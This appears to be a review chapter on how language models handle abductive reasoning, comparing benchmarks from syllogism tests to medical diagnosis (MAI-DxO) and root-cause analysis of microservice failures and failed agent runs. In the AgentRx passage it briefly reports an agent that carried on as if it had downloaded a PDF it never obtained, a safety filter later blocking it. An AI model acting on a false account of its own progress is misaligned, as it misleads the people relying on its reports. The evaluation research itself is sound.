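A test's name often doesn't show which kind of reasoning it measures. *Wiring the 'Why'* points out that WHODUNIT, a set of mysteries in which the model must name the culprit, is officially a test of deduction, although the model has to use abduction to infer a hidden cause from clues. Researchers also study abduction under names such as "clinical reasoning", "hypothesis generation" and "code debugging", often without connecting their results.

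### The same statements, two questions

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* tests deduction and abduction on very closely matched tasks. Its design is still useful, but its scores are mostly of historical interest because it tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, which were already old when the paper appeared in March 2026.

The researchers wrote 216 pairs of questions based on Peirce's bean example. Both questions in a pair start from the same two statements, such as "everything in the bag was white" and "these balls are white". In the abduction version, the model has to explain the second statement, and the right answer is that the balls were in the bag. In the deduction version, it has to choose what follows from the two statements, and the right answer is "neither", because the balls could have come from somewhere else. The options are always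 a statement, its negation and "neither", and "neither" is the right answer to exactly one question in each pair.

| Model | Abduction | Deduction | Abduction, with eight examples | Deduction, with eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 34% | 30% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 72% | 29% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 44% | 29% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37% | 53% | 75% | 85% |

Every model did worse on abduction than on deduction, with or without worked examples. Since "neither" is the correct answer to half the questions, a program that always chose it would have scored 50% on both tasks and beaten every model at abduction when the models were given no examples.

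Many of GPT-4's mistakes in the abduction version were valid deductions. If the rule is that everything white was in the bag, and these balls are white, it follows that the balls were in the bag. GPT-4 chose that answer in the abduction version too. The researchers counted it as wrong because being in the bag doesn't explain why the balls are white. In GPT-4's abduction run without examples, 42% of its answers were right, another 52% would have been right in the deduction version, and 6% would have been wrong in both.

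Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because the two versions differ only in whether they tell the model to explain a statement or draw a conclusion, and a model can miss that difference. Worked examples raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the abduction questions whose answer was "neither" from 1% to 63%, which suggests that it had misunderstood the task. But the same examples lowered GPT-4's overall score. The researchers also limited answers to ten tokens (short pieces of text), so the models couldn't write out their reasoning.

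GPT-4 showed belief bias in both deduction and abduction. This is a tendency to reason worse when the premises conflict with common sense, such as a rule that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy. Without examples, GPT-4 scored 74% on deduction questions with believable rules and 68% on those with unbelievable ones. On abduction, its score fell from 47% to 35%. An agent with this bias might reason badly about a building with unusual wiring, even if its instructions described the wiring correctly.

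### Predicting an outcome and naming its cause

Syllogisms involve rules about classes of things, but an agent mostly needs to reason about causes. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), people tend to be more confident predicting an effect from its cause than inferring a cause from its effect. They also expect a father's height to predict his son's more accurately than the reverse, although a correlation is equally strong in both directions. In some cases, they seem to consider other causes when they reason backward from an effect but forget them when they reason forward from a cause.

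Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday scenarios that asked them either to predict an outcome or to infer an earlier condition from the outcome. In one prediction scenario, the soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models often got this wrong. In the reverse version, Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, and the participant must say whether the soup was on the stove or the table. People usually got this right.

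In this case, working out the cause was easier than predicting the outcome, probably because the word "stove" is associated with warmth. The reverse version includes the fact that the soup got colder, which counteracts that association. A builder therefore can't assume that backward questions are always harder, and should include cases in both directions where the obvious association gives the wrong answer.

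Across both directions, people answered 71% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 87% and DeepSeek-R1 answered 90%. A second group of 70 people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't explain all of them. Accuracy also varied with details that shouldn't matter. When asked who was north of what, people were right 64% of the time if the landmark was a distant city, but 58% of the time if it was a nearby object such as a painting. The model that best matched people's answers was also less accurate with nearby objects.

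Studdiford and Lupyan offered only two answers to each question, so they didn't test whether a model could think of a cause unaided. They also didn't ask how confident the models were, though an agent needs to know how confident to be when several causes are possible.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked over 20 language models to judge probabilities in stories about the economy, the weather or society. Each story described two independent causes of one effect. The models answered the same 11 questions that an earlier study had put to 48 students. Some were about how likely the effect was given the causes, and others were about how likely a cause was given the effect. The models and the students both judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present.

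The students' and models' answers differed more when they reasoned backward. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, which is called explaining away. The students rated the first cause only about 10 points less likely when the second was present than when it was absent. For most models, the difference was much larger. The students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other before they knew whether the effect had occurred, even though they had been told that the causes were independent. Most models avoided this mistake.

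The stories didn't specify how common each cause was or how often it produced the effect, so the questions had no single correct answers, and these results don't show that the models explained away by the right amount. Dettki and colleagues found that most models answered as if the two causes in the story were nearly the only ones, while the students allowed more for unmentioned causes.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two causes are each present half the time, each always produces the effect, and nothing else does. When the effect occurs, the first cause is certain if the second is absent and has a probability of 50% if the second is present. Now suppose that each cause works only 60% of the time and that something unmentioned produces the effect 30% of the time. The two probabilities become 71% and 55%, so the difference falls from 50 points to 15. The students' weak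 explaining away could therefore be partly reasonable. In the cold store, a model that considers only the causes in its instructions would overlook the electrician.

Adding irrelevant text to the story made many models explain away less. Asking them to reason step by step largely reversed this effect. An agent that reads long logs full of irrelevant messages may therefore benefit from written reasoning even when the causal problem is simple.

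### Choosing an explanation and writing one

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tests abduction far more broadly. It combines 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including everyday stories, formal logic, medicine and computer security, and uses 50 records from each. The paper tests GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-27B and four smaller Gemma and Qwen models. In 21 of the datasets, the model receives all the evidence at once. In five it has to request evidence, and in one it receives the evidence in stages.

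On two datasets, ART and e-CARE, language models were more accurate at choosing an explanation from a list than at writing their own. In ART, the model gets two observations and must explain what happened in between. For example, a shop closes for the night with its cold store at 3 °C, and in the morning the staff throw out the stock. The e-CARE dataset covers everyday causes and effects. Average accuracy on ART was 84.5% for choosing and 38.2% for writing. On e-CARE, it was 82.8% for choosing and 47.5% for writing.

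The real gap is smaller, because a model can guess when it chooses from a list. Both datasets originally offered two options, so guessing would score 50%. If models guess whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 84.5% on ART means they knew about 69% of the answers, and 82.8% on e-CARE means they knew about 66%. The gap then falls from 46 points to 31 on ART and from 35 to 18 on e-CARE.

Scoring accounts for some of what remains. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each written explanation with one reference explanation and marked it right or wrong. In the cold store story, either a power cut or an open door could explain the spoiled stock. If the reference is a power cut, the model may mark an open door wrong, even though the story doesn't rule it out.

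*Wiring the 'Why'* reports very different results on the same two datasets. Its researchers scored written explanations on whether they were valid answers to the task, without requiring them to match a reference.

| | Choosing | Writing | How the written answers were scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, average in *AbductionBench* | 84.5% | 38.2% | against a reference |
| ART, GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 94.0% | for validity |
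| ART, Qwen2.5 3B | 65.8% | 64.6% | for validity |
| e-CARE, average in *AbductionBench* | 82.8% | 47.5% | against a reference |
| e-CARE, GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 93.6% | for validity |
| e-CARE, Qwen2.5 3B | 78.6% | 79.6% | for validity |

GPT-5.4 was better at writing explanations than at choosing them, and the small Qwen2.5 3B did about equally well at both. Since the gap disappears even for a weak model, the scoring must account for much of it. But validity is a low standard, because an explanation can be valid but unlikely. In a stricter comparison on ART, GPT-5.4's explanation beat the human-written one 71% of the time.

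The e-CARE comparison also sets two different skills against each other. In the dataset's original form, the model has to pick a cause or an effect in the choosing task, while in the writing task it is given both and has to explain why one leads to the other. A model could know that a power cut warms a cold store but explain the physics badly, so a low score on that writing task wouldn't show that the model couldn't think of the power cut.

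Choosing between short explanations may not require much reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice and probabilities without generating text. Jev scored 88.0% on e-CARE, and few of the language models' scores were higher. On ART it scored 86.7%, which was higher than the four small models scored when answering directly but lower than the four large ones. True Detective requires weighing many clues scattered through a long mystery, and there Jev scored 36%, compared with 73% for the best language model. Long cases are therefore a better test of whether a system can combine evidence.

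The models also scored an average of 10.6 points lower when more than one explanation in a list could be correct. This version of the task is closer to an agent's situation, because nobody tells the agent how many causes are present.

### Where written reasoning helps

On tasks that supply all the evidence at once, Salimi and colleagues tested models both with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Written reasoning often helped when the model had to combine several premises. On NeuLR, a set of logic problems, it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's score from 13% to 68%. On ProofWriter, where the model has to find a missing fact that would make a conclusion provable, it raised the small Gemma-4-E2B's score from 15% to 53%.

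Reasoning often lowered scores when the model had to propose a hypothesis more freely. With reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 77% to 65% at proposing mechanisms in materials science, and Qwen-3.5-2B fell from 35% to 19% at explaining surprising everyday events. These tasks have many reasonable answers, so a model that reasons its way to a less obvious explanation may end up further from the reference answer.

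The type of task doesn't fully predict whether written reasoning helps. On ProofWriter, it lowered Gemma-4-E4B's score from 39% to 17%, although it greatly helped the smaller model from the same family. On another logic dataset, Gemma-4-E4B fell from 40% to 3% with written reasoning, while Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from 72% to 76%. Answers on both datasets had to match the reference exactly, so Gemma-4-E4B may have lost some points by not stating its answer in the required form. Builders should test their particular model and task with and without written reasoning.

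Accuracy also tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer. The three models that Salimi and colleagues examined most closely were most accurate with short chains of reasoning, and two of them were less accurate with long chains than when they answered directly. Models probably write more when a problem is hard, so this doesn't show that extra steps cause mistakes.

The content of the reasoning was more informative than its length. The reasoning for correct answers covered 72% of the observations on average, versus 61% for incorrect answers, and compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. The reasoning for incorrect answers contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps onward. It also included a wider variety of hypotheses, so a long list of ideas isn't a sign that the model is close to the right one. An agent could check its own reasoning for unused observations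 and unresolved contradictions without knowing the answer. This check is imperfect because what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### How many explanations a model can find

Asking for several explanations avoids the problem of a single reference answer, and it suits an agent that has to notice an unlikely but dangerous cause. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models 1,500 puzzles, each with up to four input-output examples, and asked for programs that would produce those outputs. Suppose the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give 1. The program might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always return 1. All three fit the examples, but for an input of 20 the first returns 2 and the others return 1.

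A benchmark with one reference answer would reject at least one of these programs, depending on which rule its designers used. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, such scoring marks about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. A program that fails on a hidden input is wrong about that input, but the failure doesn't show that the model reasoned badly, because the examples didn't rule that program out.

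He and colleagues instead ran each program to check whether it fitted the examples, how many new inputs it could handle, and how far its outputs differed from those of the model's earlier programs. Of the 50,340 programs the nine models wrote, 17,835 (35%) fitted all the examples, 28,159 contradicted at least one, and the rest didn't run. Scoring against a single reference therefore can't explain all of the models' difficulty, because most of the programs contradicted examples the model had already seen.

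The stopping rule affects these figures, because each model continued until it had produced three bad programs. A program was bad if it didn't run, didn't fit, or mostly repeated the outputs of earlier ones. If all 13,500 runs ended this way, they produced 40,500 bad programs and 9,840 good ones, or about 0.7 good programs per model and puzzle. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, o1 and o4-mini, all now well behind the best. Of the models tested, o1 and o4-mini did clearly better than the others.

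Training on GEAR's scores raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's programs that followed the required format from 15% to 97%, but the share that fitted the examples rose only from 0.2% to 2%. Developers should report these figures separately, because otherwise a model that has only learned the format may seem to reason much better.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. In one task, the model is told which variables change when an experimenter disturbs another, and has to propose graphs of causes and effects that fit. Suppose turning off the main switch stops both the compressor and a fan. The switch may control each directly, or it may stop one of them, which then stops the other. Five graphs fit, including two in which the switch controls both machines directly and one machine also affects the other.

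Chen and colleagues measured the share of proposals that were valid, the share that were new, and the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found. They usually let the model make as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses, and the model could see its earlier proposals. On small problems, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found nearly all the valid hypotheses. On larger problems, their proposals were still all valid, but the models repeated themselves.

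| Model | Found of 160 causal graphs | Found of 125 block structures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 79% |

A program that picked one of the 160 graphs at random 160 times, allowing repeats, would find about 63% of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better than this, and Grok-4 did slightly worse. All three models would have scored 100% if they had been scored on validity alone.

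The models also tended to propose simple hypotheses. In a task about how genes interact, each hypothesis is a logical expression. Without special instructions, none of seven models found any valid expressions with more than three operators. When Chen and colleagues specified how complex each proposal should be, Grok-4 found 17% of the complex expressions. But several models then found fewer of the simple ones, and GPT-5 found fewer valid expressions overall. Allowing three times as many proposals didn't reliably help either.

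An agent would probably do best to have an ordinary program list the combinations and the language model suggest the individual causes, because a program can reliably track which combinations it has tried. If there are too many combinations to list, the agent can ask the model separately for causes in the building, the power supply and the equipment, so that the model is less likely to repeat the same few ideas.

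### When evidence arrives in stages

Salimi and colleagues tested how models revise their answers as evidence arrives. They used AthenaBench, a dataset in which the model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. The model received each case's 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns. It named a culprit after every turn and could still see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers.

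In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same culprit every time. Seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Judging by the final scores, about 326 episodes began with a wrong answer, so the models corrected only about 2% of them as more evidence arrived. Gemini-3.8-Flash improved from 40% to 44% and GPT-5.6-Luna from 24% to 30%, while the other six models' scores didn't change. Changing the answer more often didn't help by itself, since Qwen-3.5-2B did so in 48% of its episodes and never reached the right one.

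Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on their first explanation. That is plausible, but the models could also produce the same results if the most useful evidence came first or if they knew too little about the groups to use the rest. Seeing its earlier answers may also encourage a model to repeat them. A tester could separate these possibilities by giving some models all the evidence at once, reversing its order for others, and hiding the earlier answers from a third set. If models do much better when they see all the evidence at once, their difficulty is in revising an explanation.

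The model chose what to ask in five datasets, four on medical diagnosis and one on failures in cloud computing. The best model's score ranged from 10% on the cloud failures to 58% on one set of medical cases. The judge also rated whether each question or test was relevant to the correct answer. The share rated relevant fell over the course of a case for every model, and for Gemini-3.8-Flash it fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured. Easy cases tend to end early, so part of this decline comes from the harder cases that remain. A relevant first question was associated with a correct final answer.

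These multi-turn results probably underestimate what current models can do. To save money, Salimi and colleagues ran each episode only once. They also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, where it can't be turned off. Built-in reasoning lets a model work through a problem before it answers, and it might then detect that new evidence contradicts its earlier guess.

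With only 50 records, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the difference between 44% and 30% on AthenaBench could be due to chance. The judge is another source of error. Salimi and colleagues checked random samples of its verdicts and improved its instructions, but didn't systematically measure how often it agreed with people.

### Is abduction harder, or are its tests?

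*Wiring the 'Why'* pools results from three earlier studies that tested models on more than one kind of reasoning. The median accuracy was 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 29% for induction. Models that did well on deduction often did badly on abduction. The survey advises caution because few studies test the same models on different kinds of reasoning under the same conditions.

Scores also differ more between abduction datasets than these medians differ from each other. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6% on AbductionRules and 21.5% on ProofWriter, although both require finding missing knowledge in a formal system. The answers in AbductionRules are short and tightly constrained, while a ProofWriter problem may have several possible missing facts, only some of which count as correct. The choice of dataset could therefore make abduction look easier or harder than deduction.

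Salimi and colleagues left out datasets that current models already solve almost perfectly. This is sensible for comparing models, but it means the average score doesn't measure how well models handle abduction in general. Their main comparison is between choosing and writing explanations. Models might also do worse at writing predictions than at choosing them, but the comparison includes no matching deduction task to test this.

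None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and scores can change quickly. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, GPT-5.4 scored 43% on True Detective, slightly below the human average of 47%. Gemini-3.8-Flash, a later model, scored 73% in AbductionBench, which used a different sample of the True Detective stories.

The evidence for a general gap between deduction and abduction is weak. The syllogism study matched its questions well but used old models and confusing instructions, and in the soup example the abductive question was easier. There is better evidence for two narrower weaknesses, failing to give all the explanations that fit and failing to revise a first guess. HypoSpace used a program to count the valid hypotheses, so the first weakness cannot be an artifact of a judge or a reference answer. The evidence for the second comes from one dataset and from models with their built-in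 reasoning turned off.

A builder could directly measure the gap between deduction and abduction with a simulated cold store. The simulator would generate a few hundred faults and their effects. In half the questions, the model would predict the readings from a fault, and in the other half it would name a fault that explains the readings. In each direction, it would choose from a list on some questions and write its own answer on others. The simulator would check the written answers and accept any fault that produced the readings, so a model would not lose marks for a valid but unexpected explanation. If a model's written answers were correct for 80% of the predictions but only 60% of the causes, the builder could be fairly confident that abduction was harder for it.

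## Diagnosing illness and software failures with language models

Doctors and software engineers rarely get all the evidence for a diagnosis at once. They decide what to ask or test next, and they often learn the true cause later. Researchers can therefore use medical and software cases to test language models on the whole process of diagnosis, from the first symptom to a verifiable cause.

### One model in five roles

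Microsoft's system for diagnosing illness, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five roles, which DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and reorders it as evidence arrives.
- One picks up to three tests a round, preferring those that would help to separate the competing diagnoses.
- One argues against the current favourite, for example by pointing out symptoms it doesn't explain.
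- One compares prices. It suggests a cheaper test if that would be equally informative, and it can veto an expensive test that would add little.
- One checks the reasoning for contradictions and the names of the tests for errors.

In one case, a patient had been falling repeatedly for months, had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and had lost some teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO identified two possible causes of vitamin C deficiency, a gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy as a possible diagnosis, and a blood test confirmed it. Scurvy is a single cause that explains the weak legs, bruises and bleeding gums.

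A single example can't show how often the extra roles help. But when the researchers reviewed some of the cases, they found that GPT-5 and o3 working alone sometimes stuck to a wrong initial diagnosis. Salimi and colleagues found the same weakness with cyberattacks.

The list of three ranks diseases by probability, so a rare disease that kills within hours could drop off it, as the power cut could when the clock stopped. A builder could reserve one place on the list for the most dangerous disease that is still plausible, and have the cost role consider both a test's price and the harm the test could prevent.

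### What the simulated cases leave out

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study from *Science* that compared MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the physicians could use reference materials. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. DoNews reports that there were 304 of these cases, so chance can't explain the gap on those cases. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

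The physicians' score depends partly on the conditions of the test. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that an earlier version of MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate, which was therefore about 21% or lower. Since then, the physicians' score has risen to 36%, while the system's has hardly changed. The reference materials may explain some of the rise, but the two groups of physicians may also have differed.

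Generalists would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist, so the comparison on the journal's cases is partly with people working outside their usual job. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, and the system led by 33 points on those, compared with 47 on the journal's cases.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients and that the test costs were estimates. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

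A simulation built from case reports also makes some parts of the job easier. Somebody has already solved the case and written down the findings that mattered, whereas a real patient might not think to mention a past gastric bypass. Real tests, unlike simulated ones, can take days or cause pain. Because the journal publishes cases that turned out to be interesting, they can't be used to measure how often the system would order needless tests for someone with nothing seriously wrong.

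A model's training data may also include some of the published cases. A tester can check for this by comparing the model's scores on cases published before and after its training cutoff.

### A shop whose carts stopped working

Many websites consist of dozens of small programs (microservices) that call each other over a network. When one fails, the programs that depend on it return errors too, so an engineer often sees several symptoms with one cause. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows such a failure in a demonstration online shop.

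Shoppers get errors when they use their carts. Both the program behind the web pages (frontend) and the one that manages carts (cart) return errors, and cart's error rate has risen from 1.7% to 32.5%. The program that keeps track of stock (inventory) reports no errors at all. The relevant part of the dependency graph is

frontend → cart → inventory

where each arrow means "calls". Errors spread in the opposite direction, from the program that receives a call to the one that made it. The likeliest shared cause of the errors in frontend and cart is therefore in cart itself or further to the right.

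Kubernetes, the software that runs the shop, keeps one or more copies of each program going. These copies are called pods. Other programs send their calls to an address called a Service, which passes each call to a pod whose labels match the ones it is looking for. This suggests at least four candidate causes, and the agent can work out what each would lead to:

| Candidate cause | Cart logs refused connections | Inventory's pods are running | Service has pods to pass calls to |
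|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in cart's own code | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong port number in cart's settings | yes | yes | yes |
| All of inventory's pods have stopped | yes | no | no |
| Service looks for the wrong labels | yes | yes | no |

The agent first reads cart's log. In one pod, logged connection refusals from inventory rose from 43 before the failure to 609 during it, which makes a bug in cart's code unlikely. If cart couldn't reach inventory, inventory's traffic should also have collapsed, and it did, from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. Inventory was still handling requests at 01:59:22, and the surge of refusals began one second later.

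Cart would log the same refusals if it were calling the wrong port, so the agent still has to inspect the Service. Here the Service selected no pods, which rules out the wrong port. Inspecting the pods would show whether they had stopped or had the wrong labels. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, describe a label mismatch in another shop. A Service was set to select pods with the labels "app=currencyservice" and "env=production", but the pods didn't have the second label.

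Bi and colleagues gave the cart failure to several diagnostic programs. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and a simple agent that queried the records as a database both correctly blamed inventory. Both used the model GPT-6 Luna. Two agents built to diagnose such failures traced the problem only as far as cart. FoA follows written procedures, and the one it matched to this failure doesn't include reading logs. mABC follows the chain of calls and looks only at calls that a program receives. Inventory was no longer receiving any, so mABC never considered it.

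A statistical method called NSigma did no better. It looks for measurements that have risen unusually far, and it ranked the collapse in inventory's request count second to last of 373. An agent should therefore also look for activity that has dropped or stopped, since an inactive program may be causing all the abnormal measurements elsewhere.

### How often agents find the cause

Bi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 90 failures from eight public datasets. They counted an answer as correct if the first component listed was a true cause. Averaged over three mid-priced models, the three simple set-ups that left the investigation to the model scored 65% to 77%. The five specially built agents scored 16% to 53%, the statistical and causal methods 6% to 39%, and random guessing 5.5%. With Codex, GPT-6 Luna averaged 69%, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both reached 87%.

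The result doesn't prove that fixed procedures are harmful. In its original tests, FoA received the type of fault with each alert and used it to choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld that information because it would have given away part of the answer. They also note that nobody has yet removed the fixed steps from one of these agents to test whether the agent improves.

Models have scored much lower on OpenRCA, an older benchmark released in 2025 with 335 failures and 68 GB of records. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude 3.5, solved only about 11% of the failures, even with an agent built for the task. Scores have since improved, but *DataTrace* (November 2026) reports that even strong models still solve well under half.

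OpenRCA requires a model to name the time the failure began, the component responsible and the reason. A model that got each part right 75% of the time, independently, would get all three right in 42% of cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that OpenRCA supplies neither the time of the fault nor a period known to be free of faults for comparison. Bi and colleagues took 14 of their 90 failures from OpenRCA, but they supplied both the fault period and a fault-free period and asked only for the component, so their 87% doesn't mean that models have nearly solved OpenRCA.

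Wang and colleagues built Cloud-OpsBench to test how agents investigate as well as what they conclude. They caused 754 failures of 57 types in two demonstration systems, a shop with 11 microservices and a train-booking site with 41. For each failure, they recorded what 12 diagnostic tools would return, so agents can choose their own checks but all see the same incident. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the right component and the right fault. The evidence counts as complete only if the agent's checks connect the symptom to the fault by one of the routes the researchers accept.

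| Model | Shop: correct | Shop: complete evidence | Trains: correct | Trains: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 19% | 26% | 26% |

These are five of the 11 models that Wang and colleagues tested. The average across all 11 was 59% for the shop and 49% for the trains.

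In the train system, many programs share one database, so they all log errors when it fails. Agents often blamed one of these programs instead of the database, mistaking an effect of the common cause for the cause itself. Qwen3.5-Plus named the right type of fault in 79% of the train cases but the right component in only 67%.

GPT-5 often reached the right answer without complete evidence, in 33% of the shop cases and 29% of the train cases. Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three of the models. In 73, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it guessed between causes that it couldn't distinguish with its evidence, and in the remaining five it found a valid route that the researchers hadn't listed. A correct guess is of limited use because an engineer still has to find out what to repair.

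How the agent organizes its work also affects how much it checks. With GLM-5.1 as the model and a higher limit on tool calls, a basic agent found the right answer in 55% of the train cases and complete evidence in 38%. Running the same model inside Codex raised these figures to 67% and 81%.

Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, also score the evidence. They released 400 failures in one demonstration shop and 103 in another. Over 6,000 teams entered competitions based on them, but the paper doesn't report any model's accuracy. Bi and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the difficulty, since their three simple set-ups scored 52% to 71% on 17 failures, 12 of them from the smaller set.

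For the 400 failures, Cai and colleagues give 40% of the marks for identifying the component, 40% for the type of fault, 10% for citing the expected evidence and 10% for brevity. An agent that guessed every answer correctly but cited no relevant evidence could therefore score 90 out of 100. On the smaller set, where evidence and the chain of causes are worth 30%, it would score 70.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

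When agents themselves fail, their developers have to find the cause in a long record of messages and commands. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs and marked the critical step in each, the first error from which the agent never recovered.

Their program, also called AgentRx, first converts the record to a standard format. It then uses a language model to write checks from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any rules the agent had to follow, and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a shop's customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, AgentRx can write a check that recounts them in the product data. It applies the checks at each step and lists every violation with its evidence. Finally, a language model reads the run and the list, picks the critical step and assigns it to one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output.

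The table compares GPT-5 reading the record by itself with the best version of AgentRx in each setting.

| Setting | Failed runs | Median steps | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

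Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over an earlier method. The gain over GPT-5 alone is 2 to 13 percentage points. Choosing the best version separately for each setting probably makes AgentRx look slightly better than it is. For cloud incidents, the best version used only a checklist of the nine categories and none of the violations.

The violations can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one run, the agent proceeded as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, and planned its work around the file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent. AgentRx identified the block as the cause of the failure. The block was a real problem, but the earlier mistake about the PDF had already ruined the run.

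People don't always agree on the critical step either. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which uses long records, two annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and their choices typically differed by about five steps. A program's choice may therefore be reasonable even if it differs from the reference answer. A more direct test would be to correct the suspected step, rerun the agent from there several times and see how often it succeeds.

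### Why the scores differ so much

The Cloud-OpsBench results show how much scores depend on the scoring standard. In the shop, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases, both the component and the fault in 68%, and both with complete evidence in about 35%. All three figures come from the same investigations, so a reader who compared only the headline scores of two benchmarks could easily conclude that one sets harder problems when it only scores more strictly.

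The instructions and settings probably matter too. Qwen3.5-27B scored 72% and 56% on the two systems in Wang and colleagues' tests, but no model scored above 10% when Salimi and colleagues used a sample of the same failures. Both teams required answers to name the right component and the right fault. But Wang and colleagues gave each model a list of the allowed answers, while Salimi and colleagues used their own prompt, turned off built-in reasoning and had another model judge the fault. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

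The number of candidates explains differences in accuracy less well than it first appears to. AgentRx was most accurate on the shortest runs, where even a random choice among three steps would be right a third of the time, compared with 3% for 36 steps. But runs of different lengths also came from different kinds of task, which may also have affected accuracy. Across fields, having more candidates doesn't always go with lower accuracy. MAI-DxO's scores are among the highest here, although a doctor has thousands of diseases to consider and the failures that Bi and colleagues used typically had about 29 candidate components.

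Models may do so well in medicine because they have better causal knowledge of it. They learn from textbooks that describe what most diseases do to the body, but few texts describe how one company's programs depend on each other. This explanation is conjecture, since no study has varied a model's knowledge across both fields. Wang and colleagues did measure the effect of adding experience, by showing three models successful past investigations of failures with similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% for the shop but fell from 58% to 56% for the trains. All the examples came from GPT-5, which had solved almost none of the hardest train failures, so the models had few or no examples of those to learn from.

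Records can also lack the necessary clues. Bi and colleagues screened 542 failures to choose their 90, and rejected 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault. No agent could reliably solve such cases, so keeping them in a benchmark limits the score any agent can reach. In the hardest train failures, slow networks and overloaded processors left every program looking healthy, and the best of the 11 models solved 29%. Published medical cases are probably easier in this respect because a doctor has already removed most of the irrelevant detail. A tester could measure this by adding ordinary, unrelated findings to the cases and checking how far the scores fall.

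Better models explain some of the gap between old and new results. On Bi and colleagues' 90 failures, replacing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points for the two agents that chose their own checks. Sol examined the faulty component only a few percentage points more often than Luna did, so most of its advantage came from drawing the right conclusion about components that Luna had also examined.
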